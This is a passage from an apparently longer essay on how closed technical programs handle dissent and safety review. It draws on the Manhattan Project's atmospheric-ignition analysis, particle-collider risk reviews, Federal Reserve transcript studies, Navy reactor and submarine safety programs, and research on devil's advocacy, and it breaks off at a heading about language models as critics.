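Scientists recognised the danger in both cases. Bohr, Szilard and Franck saw the arms race coming years before it began. Scientists were able to speak up both times, but it was much easier in 1949, because the commission had asked for advice. Oppenheimer's behaviour changed with his position. In 1945, by Teller's account, he told Teller that scientists should stay out of politics. Four years later he signed a report that described the Super as a possible weapon of genocide.

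The two cases differ most at the third step. In 1945 the people who carried an objection upward could hold it back or add their own views to it, as Groves and Compton did. In 1949 Lilienthal was legally responsible for advising the President and sent him the committee's own words. The same package included the views of the opposing commissioners, so Truman could see who disagreed and why. Some dissent over the atomic bomb had also reached senior officials directly, since Bohr had reached Roosevelt and Bard had reached Stimson.

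A good channel to the President did not guarantee a fair hearing at the fourth step. Johnson sent Truman the military's case separately, and the three advisers seldom discussed the matter together. But Acheson did answer the dissenters' main argument, while Franck's group received no answer. The dissenters' proposal to Truman failed because the deciding officials saw Stalin differently, and a better route to the President would not have changed that.

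### What carries over to technical warnings

When Segrè noticed the danger from uranium stored at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project acted quickly, and Oppenheimer, who later discouraged Teller's petition, supported the safety work. Groves could hold back a petition without affecting the bomb, but ignoring Segrè's warning risked an accident that would have damaged his own project. A closed program can therefore suppress moral dissent and still deal well with a technical hazard, although managers sometimes ignore warnings even when it is in their interest to listen, as they did before the Challenger accident.

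Technical warnings are also easier to settle than political ones. In 1949 the commissioners told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might release enough radioactivity to pollute the atmosphere dangerously. They hoped to have a tentative answer soon from calculations, but they could not have calculated how Stalin would respond to American restraint. An official can also reasonably tell a physicist that diplomacy is outside her expertise, but cannot use that reason to ignore her warnings about radiation.

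The evidence about retaliation and blocked channels applies better to technical dissent. A manager who can hold back a petition can also hold back a test report, and people who see a colleague lose a clearance over policy may become more careful about reporting faults. Nichols's charges are the clearest example, because in them he held a technical opinion against Oppenheimer as well as a moral one.

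The scientists who considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere had to estimate the chance that it would, which was a question of physics. They also had to make a moral judgment about how large a chance to accept on behalf of people who knew nothing about it.

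## Checking for catastrophe without outside reviewers

In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, Oppenheimer and a few other theoretical physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. They were considering whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite a tank of deuterium when Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If that energy made more of them fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

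Oppenheimer took a train across half the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, go over the question again at Los Alamos.

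### Why the air does not burn

The fullest account of the physics is LA-602, a secret report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, so it may not match the reasoning the physicists relied on in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke explain its argument in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

A fire spreads only if burning produces heat faster than heat escapes. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless extreme heat makes them move very fast. When two do fuse, the fragments fly apart and heat the nuclei around them, which could keep the reaction going. But the hot nuclei also heat the electrons in the air, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the burning region.

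Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the more pessimistic of two versions, they ignored the repulsion between nuclei and assumed that any two that met would react.

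Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. But to heat enough air to roughly that temperature, a bomb would have had to fission about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The first test fissioned about one kilogram. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still concluded that "further work on the subject" was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

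Some of that work began in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. The team found that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In an interview with Web of Stories, Teller said these measurements and later calculations by his protégé Lowell Wood had raised the assurance of safety from one in a million to "one in many trillions". In 1979 Wood and Thomas Weaver concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans under any circumstances.

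### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about the episode, based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), she wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate met this limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

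There are good reasons to doubt the story. Many of Compton's quotations in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questioned how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and insisted that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also said that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's.

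Bethe's objection does not quite settle the matter, because people can be more or less sure of a fact of physics, such as whether air can burn in this way. Teller was willing to put a number on his confidence, and apparently someone else at Los Alamos was too. Hamming (1998), a mathematician who worked there, recalled a colleague asking him to check some figures, which turned out to be the probability that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Both accounts are recollections from decades later, and neither supports a limit of three in a million.

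If Compton did set that limit, it was high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

### A check from inside

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's concern seriously and putting some of their best people on it, when another team might have dismissed it. But he argues that their working conditions made a mistake hard to find. Secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation on which everyone's life might depend received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also wanted the bomb to work, which gave them a motive to accept a reassuring answer.

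Hamming's story fits this criticism. He told his colleague that the arithmetic seemed right, but that he was unsure about the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen react, because nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The colleague replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics, and left. Hamming had found the weakest part of the argument, but it was outside his assignment.

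People who had not done the calculations had to take them on trust. Bethe said it never occurred to him at the Trinity test that the air might catch fire, and he was worried instead about the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design. James Conant, who helped run the wartime research effort, was less sure. The flash was brighter and longer than he expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

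In 1946, before the United States tested a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll, Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. The letter reached General Groves, though it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bethe explained publicly that month why neither air nor water would explode. Bridgman had found no error, but the calculations did not address his question about who could justify taking the risk.

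Assembling an outside panel during the war would have been hard, because so many of the best nuclear physicists in the United States and Britain already worked on the bomb. But as Ord suggests, the project could have asked a separate team of its own scientists to analyse the problem, or a red team to argue against going ahead. Neither would have required telling anyone outside the project.

### Castle Bravo and the limits of expert calculation

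Ord doubts the wartime calculation mainly because of a mistake that Los Alamos made twelve years later. The Castle Bravo bomb, tested on 1 March 1954, used lithium and deuterium as fuel. When neutrons hit lithium-6, they produce tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had discounted lithium-7, but very fast neutrons can make tritium from it too, and by Ord's account it supplied more of the energy than the lithium-6 did.

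Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8, and a chronicle reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives 4 to 6. The actual yield was about 15 megatons, nearly twice the highest of these figures. The explosion left some scientific instruments unable to record its full effects. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

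The same laboratory made both calculations in secret, and both depended on predicting which nuclei would react in extreme conditions. The Bravo team had more time and knew more about fusion than the wartime team. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in a calculation that might affect all of humanity should be below 1%, and he doubts that the wartime team could have claimed this, given what happened later.

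The comparison is weaker in other ways. Bravo's designers were trying to predict a quantity, and they left out a reaction that made the explosion larger. The ignition team only needed to show that losses exceeded gains, and it exaggerated the gains on purpose. LA-602 also considered reactions involving other nuclei, including hydrogen from steam over the oceans, so it at least checked for the kind of omission the Bravo team made. Bravo is good evidence that capable physicists can overlook an important reaction when the stakes are high. It is poor evidence of how often they do, because it is famous for the size of its error, and an error rate would also have to count the predictions that came out right.

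### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a general rule. A safety report does not give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A, and let ¬A mean that the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance of that.

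Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is eleven times the stated risk. About nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the program refines its calculation until the stated risk is one in a billion, the total barely falls, to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. If reviewers instead cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

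The rule applies to any safety case, including one for an AI system, but it matters most when the stated risk is tiny. If the stated risk is 10%, a small chance of a flaw will hardly change the total.

It helps to know what kind of flaw to look for. Ord and colleagues distinguish the theory behind an argument, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units, which was a failure of calculation. Hamming's colleague had asked for a check of only the calculation.

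The rate at which serious arguments contain serious flaws is uncertain. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also estimate from hospital studies that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure is a good guide to the error rate of a team of physicists who know that everyone's life may depend on the answer, but both make a rate of one in a billion hard to believe.

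The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and a critic can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a suitable estimate. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, since the air would not have burned even if LA-602 had contained a serious error. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than whether to proceed.

### What makes a second opinion independent

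Extra reviewers help only if they catch errors that the others miss. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing an error. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose that half the time the five share a blind spot, so they either all catch the error or all miss it. The chance that all five miss it rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or about 15%.

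| Reviewers | All miss the error if independent | All miss it if they share one blind spot half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15% |

Two independent reviewers are more likely to catch an error than ten reviewers who, half the time, share the same blind spot. A program that responds to doubt by adding more of its own experts may therefore become more confident without becoming much safer.

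*Independent review* means a check by people who do not depend on the program for their information, assumptions or careers. The wartime checks fell short on all three. Bethe worked separately from Teller, but both worked on the bomb, and neither had measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses. Teller deserves credit for raising the danger himself, but he then helped write the report on it, so he was not a second reviewer. He also badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, the weapon that made the question more pressing.

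Nobody had told Zucker and his colleagues at Oak Ridge what their measurements were for, so they were independent in the sense that they had no reason to hope for a reassuring number. But compartmentalization also kept most of the context from them, which left them poorly placed to say whether a different reaction was the one to worry about.

Separate arguments can also provide independent checks, provided they do not share assumptions. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. If they rely on the same unmeasured quantity, that chance may be close to 1%.

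### Safety reviews that outsiders could read

Particle physicists faced a similar question half a century later, and published their answers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people worried that it might create a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. According to Ord and colleagues, the main argument in the reviews that followed was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. Arnon Dar and two colleagues estimated the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, and their analysis was a key part of the case for the collider.

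Because the reviews were public, people who had no part in the collider could criticize them. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out mistakes in how Brookhaven's report and different versions of the analysis stated the probabilities. His larger objection was that a risk that seemed reassuringly small could still be too high. A risk of two in a billion per year comes to two in a hundred million over ten years. Multiplied by six billion people, that allows for 120 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent thought that physicists had underestimated how serious small risks of catastrophe are, and that a much lower limit was needed.

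Ord and colleagues also pointed out that Dar's analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to establish.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem in 2005. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. They addressed this with a model of when planets form. If planets were usually destroyed young, observers would tend to live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years with a flawed argument for its safety, but the corrected argument gave a lower risk than the original.

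Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a three-layer safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to Ord and colleagues, they first argued that any tiny black hole the collider made would evaporate. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. If that was wrong too, black holes that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer guards against an error in the one before it, but all three rely on physicists' understanding of gravity.

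Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure is much better read as the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound than as the overall risk, because the chance of an error somewhere in the argument must be vastly greater. Ord and colleagues said the LHC's safety report should not be the last word. They calculated that even if the chance of a flaw were only one in ten thousand, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000, and they saw no argument for so low a figure. Their calculation probably gives too little credit to the separate layers of the safety argument, since a flaw in one would leave the others intact.

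These reviews were not independent, even though they were published. Mangano worked at CERN, which runs the LHC, and most people with the expertise to assess a collider have some interest in seeing it run. But anyone who distrusted the reviewers could read their reasoning, and within five years of the Brookhaven collider's opening, outsiders had found mistakes in the numbers and a gap in the logic. LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s, after governments had exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

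## When closed doors improve judgment

Outsiders found mistakes in the collider reviews because physicists had published the reviews. But there is a good case for letting people work out an argument in private before they publish it. They may keep a half-formed doubt to themselves if a mistake will go on the record, and they may go on defending a position they took in public after they have stopped believing it.

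James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, because full publicity would have made its members more reluctant to say what they thought. He had helped write the Constitution, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it. His argument also covers only fear of the public. An engineer who is afraid of her manager gains little from a closed door when the manager is in the room.

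### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee. At full strength the committee has 19 members, who all speak at meetings, but only 12 of them vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no record from the tapes survived. In October 1993 most of them learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that the committee could not function if members had to worry about the publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

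Researchers could therefore compare what people said when they thought no outsider would ever read it with what they said once they knew outsiders would. Meade and Stasavage did this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At these meetings Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the committee voted. The study coded whether each speaker disagreed with him. After 1993 members were less likely to do so, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Their votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change. That makes publicity a more likely cause than a general decline in disagreement.

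Spoken disagreement is hard to count, however. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reported that 28% of voters and 34% of non-voters had objected to Greenspan's proposed rate. She later corrected these figures to 11.8% and 19.3%, still well above the 7.5% who dissented in official votes. She said the article's conclusions stood but did not say whether the error affected her work with Stasavage. Their main finding does have separate support. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, compiled members' recommendations from 1970 to 2008 and also found less disagreement after 1993.

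Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse advice. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for both *discipline*, where people prepare better because others will judge them, and *conformity*, where they avoid standing out. They used an algorithm that groups words by topic to analyse what each committee member talked about. They analysed the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, separately from the discussion of policy, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

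In the policy discussion, members spoke 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions, which suggests they were reading prepared remarks. But the Fed had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy had changed. To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers had more need to build a reputation.

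Hansen and colleagues found both effects. When discussing the economy, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than veterans did, relative to how each group had behaved before. When discussing policy, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and used language more typical of people who agreed with Greenspan. The evidence of conformity depends partly on the measure, since the comparison showed no significant difference when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's coding of disagreement.

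Hansen and colleagues compared the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity by measuring how well a member's topics predicted what other members discussed later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting, so the benefit seems to have been at least as large as the harm. But influence over what a committee discusses does not necessarily improve its decisions.

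Iaryczower and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. They built a statistical model of how members balance their information, policy leanings and reputations, and used it to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy. Members did so more often under secrecy in booms and under publicity in recessions. Publicity did better overall, mainly because members suppressed their biases to look competent. The result depends on the model, which was also used to infer the right policy, and on treating errors in booms and recessions as equally bad.

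Greenspan was therefore largely right about how publication would change the conversation, but little evidence suggests that publication made the committee's advice worse. Some of the disagreement may also have moved into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, who joined the committee in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each Washington governor privately in the week before a meeting. Those visits probably do not explain how newcomers behaved, because Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out of the analysis.

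Even before 1993, the committee was much less closed than a weapons program. The Fed kept only the discussion private. Outsiders knew what interest rate the committee had chosen and how each member had voted, and they could watch what happened to prices and jobs. A secret laboratory usually hides its decisions and results as well.

### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, is closed in this fuller sense, and it has one of the best safety records of any organization that handles dangerous technology. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948. It is now a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for everything from reactor research and design to crew training and the disposal of radioactive parts. By 2003, American naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident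 Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

That is a strong record, but it does not prove that the risk is tiny. If the true rate were one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,500. Secrecy cannot explain the record either, because the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had several serious reactor accidents. At Chazhma Bay in 1985, for example, ten people died when a submarine's reactor ran out of control during refuelling.

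The board that investigated the Columbia shuttle loss looked for explanations in how Naval Reactors works. Contractors there put their technical recommendations in formal written reports, which other engineers review. The recommendations are supposed to be based on technical need, whatever headquarters may want. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to examine the decision critically themselves. Reinartz, by contrast, took silence as agreement before the Challenger launch.

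Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, so its staff are less likely to mistake a safety limit for a matter of convenience, as the operators at Chernobyl did. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most disputes over a particular ship's schedule last. From 1996 to 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident.

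Much of this describes how the program is meant to work, and the board did not test how easily junior staff could object. Rickover, who ran the program for more than thirty years, was famously domineering, so disagreeing with him was probably uncomfortable. That may have made written reports more important, since a leader can shout down an objection in a meeting more easily than he can remove one from a report that other engineers have reviewed.

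### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the accident. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

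Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. Someone had noticed the danger, but the schedule limited how much anyone learned about it.

The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out and to make sure a flooding submarine can get back to the surface. It covers the design, materials, construction and testing of the parts those two goals depend on.

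Certification requires what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*: test results, weld records and other documents, signed by the people who did the work. If the evidence for a part is missing, the Navy cannot certify the part, however good the work was. Auditors check samples of the work and records on each submarine before its sea trials, and separately inspect the shipyards and offices that do the work. After a repair, the crew or shipyard must document that the part meets the standard again.

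SUBSAFE divides control among three headquarters offices. One sets the technical requirements, another manages the submarines' cost and schedule, and a third audits compliance. A program manager needs the technical office's approval for any exception. The official who certifies a submarine for sea trials has to confirm that the offices agree and that someone has dealt with any dissenting opinions. SUBSAFE therefore keeps the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers had expected NASA to do.

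From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. From then until 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect a little, because losses had already become rarer. In the roughly 18 years from the end of the Second World War through the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines, the other two in 1949 and 1958. At that rate it could have expected to lose six or seven more by 2003. Better designs and training probably also helped, but a drop that large is good evidence that SUBSAFE worked.

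In the mid-1980s a review of SUBSAFE found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. This looks like an early stage of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, and the Navy found it before losing a certified submarine. Paper evidence can also be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a Washington State foundry pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying decades of test results for steel used in Navy submarines.

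### What the Columbia board took from the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented both Navy programs as models for NASA. It put the most emphasis on who could waive a technical requirement. In the Navy, this was up to engineers who were not responsible for cost or schedule, while at NASA it was up to program managers, which is how Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint.

NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and it was still true in 2003. The board wanted an independent technical authority with as much say as program managers.

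Its third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets and certifies them ready for launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this review and 14.6% for commercial ones. The gap probably exaggerates the review's benefit, because the two groups may have flown different rockets with different amounts of experience behind them. Comparing NASA with the Navy requires the same caution, because NASA had far less operating experience to learn from. By 2003 the shuttles had spent a total of about three years in orbit.

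### Robert Peurifoy and the older bombs

Nuclear weapons programs also had skilled engineers and strict secrecy, but they took much longer to correct faults that their own experts had found. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. That year the Pentagon adopted a standard requiring new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in such an accident.

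Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, came to doubt the safety of many older designs. They showed that a fire could char a circuit board until it conducted electricity, which might let current bypass the safety switches. Their solution was to seal the firing circuits behind a barrier. A "strong link" would let power through only after receiving a unique signal, and a "weak link" would fail early in a fire and leave the bomb unable to detonate.

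Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and spent most of the next two decades trying to get the older weapons fixed, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, formally warned the Atomic Energy Commission about the older weapons. The first bomb with a new safety system entered service in 1977. But the armed services preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than refit old ones, and bombers stayed on alert with the old designs. One of those bombers caught fire in North Dakota in September 1980 and burned for hours, while a strong wind kept the flames away from its nuclear weapons.

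In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of the stockpile. They reported that December that only about half of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system, and they urged the government to refit or retire the rest. They also said newer computer calculations had revealed a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion in some warheads than the designers had believed. In June, soon after The Washington Post reported on the safety problems, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered the missiles that worried Peurifoy most removed from bombers on alert.

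Peurifoy's warning passed the first three steps within about a year of his promotion, then stalled at the fourth for roughly sixteen years. Sandia could prove a circuit was unsafe but could not take a bomb off an aircraft. Defenders of the delay could point out that no American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, despite dozens of accidents. Outside attention seems to have sped up the response in 1990, although the Cold War was ending and taking weapons off alert had become much easier to accept.

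### Can good organization prevent accidents?

Two schools of researchers have drawn opposite lessons from such histories. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley developed *high-reliability theory* from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They argue that an organization can operate dangerous technology with very few serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from small errors.

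The sociologist Charles Perrow's *normal-accident theory*, set out in 1984, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that faults combine in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding a backup makes the system more complex and can create new ways to fail.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a long series of close calls in the records, including the Thule crash, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour high-reliability theory. The bomber at Thule was watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked if contact with the base broke off. If the plane had hit the base, it might have destroyed the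 radar and produced the signs of attack it was there to check. Sagan also found that military organizations often learned little from such incidents because they had reasons to hide them or explain them away, which secrecy made easier.

La Porte replied that the theories were not really rivals, since his group had asked how some organizations do so well and had never claimed that they could not fail. He had a point, but each theory is hard to test. Normal-accident theory does not predict when an accident will happen, so a good safety record never refutes it. High-reliability researchers chose organizations that were already succeeding, the reverse of groupthink research's bias toward failures.

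The Columbia board used both theories. It based its picture of a good safety culture on the first and took from the second a warning that adding layers of protection does not always improve safety.

### Feedback, stability and the power to refuse

Three conditions help explain why the Navy programs did better than the shuttle and the older bombs. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Program | Frequent feedback on safety | Mature, slowly changing technology | People outside the production line could refuse |
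| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval Reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SUBSAFE | Yes, from tests and audits | Yes | Yes |
| Shuttle boosters | Yes, but NASA misread it | No | No |
| Older nuclear weapons | Little | Yes | No |

*Feedback* matters because experts working in private can correct one another only if they can find out when they are wrong. A reactor that runs every day produces many small faults to learn from, while a bomb in storage may show no sign of trouble for decades. But feedback can be misread, as NASA misread the damage to the shuttle's seals.

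When a technology is stable, an organization has time to learn which requirements matter and write them down. SUBSAFE's auditors can compare a weld with a standard because the Navy already knows what a good weld looks like. But flaws in a mature design remain until someone fixes them, as the older bombs showed.

Authority outside the production line fits the record best, but four well-known cases are too few to establish that it matters most. It is also not enough by itself. The chief design engineer of the Chernobyl reactors had the technical authority to change the control rods and did not use it. The power to refuse also works best when its holders can demand specific evidence, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how a new technology can fail.

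The Navy learned what standards submarine piping had to meet only after Thresher sank, but it began learning about reactors while they were still on land. In 1953 Rickover's engineers started up a full-sized prototype of the first submarine reactor inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert. They found and fixed many of its faults there before USS Nautilus went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955.

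## Dissent built into the procedure

Rickover's engineers could run a reactor in the desert and see what broke. A program that cannot safely try out the danger it fears has to rely more on people's objections. *Structured dissent* is a procedure that obliges a group to hear or answer those objections, and it takes four main forms:

- An *assigned critic*, or devil's advocate, argues against the plan the group prefers, whatever the critic privately thinks. This mainly helps with the fourth step of a warning, because the group has to weigh at least one objection.
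- A *rival analysis team* works on the same question separately. A *red team* is a rival team whose job is to attack a plan or system in order to find its faults. Rival teams can notice dangers that the first team missed, which is the first step, and give leaders a second opinion to weigh.
- A *dissent channel* lets employees send an objection past their own managers. It helps with speaking up and with reaching those who decide, and it helps with weighing too if someone has to investigate and reply.
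- *Stop-work authority* lets a person halt the work before anyone else agrees that there is a danger. The message still has to travel upward, but the work does not continue while it does.

### Assigned critics

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory research on devil's advocacy. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The comparison group usually received an expert's recommendation without any criticism of it. The result is therefore good evidence that some criticism is better than none, but it doesn't show whether an assigned critic is the best person to provide it.

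Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

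Surprisingly, the advocate who believed the assigned position also did worse. This may be because an objection carries less information when someone has been told to make it. If 10% of plans are dangerous, and a sincere engineer objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, her objection raises the chance that a plan is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 10%, and only the arguments can change it. Listeners may also consider arguments less carefully when they come from someone playing a role.

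Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real differences of opinion among group members did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from looking mainly for information that supported their view. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. They were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate.

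A program that wants better criticism should therefore first make sure that people who disagree are in the room, then use the role to give them time to speak. De Dreu and Weingart note, however, that the benefit of disagreement fades as conflict intensifies.

### Language models as critics

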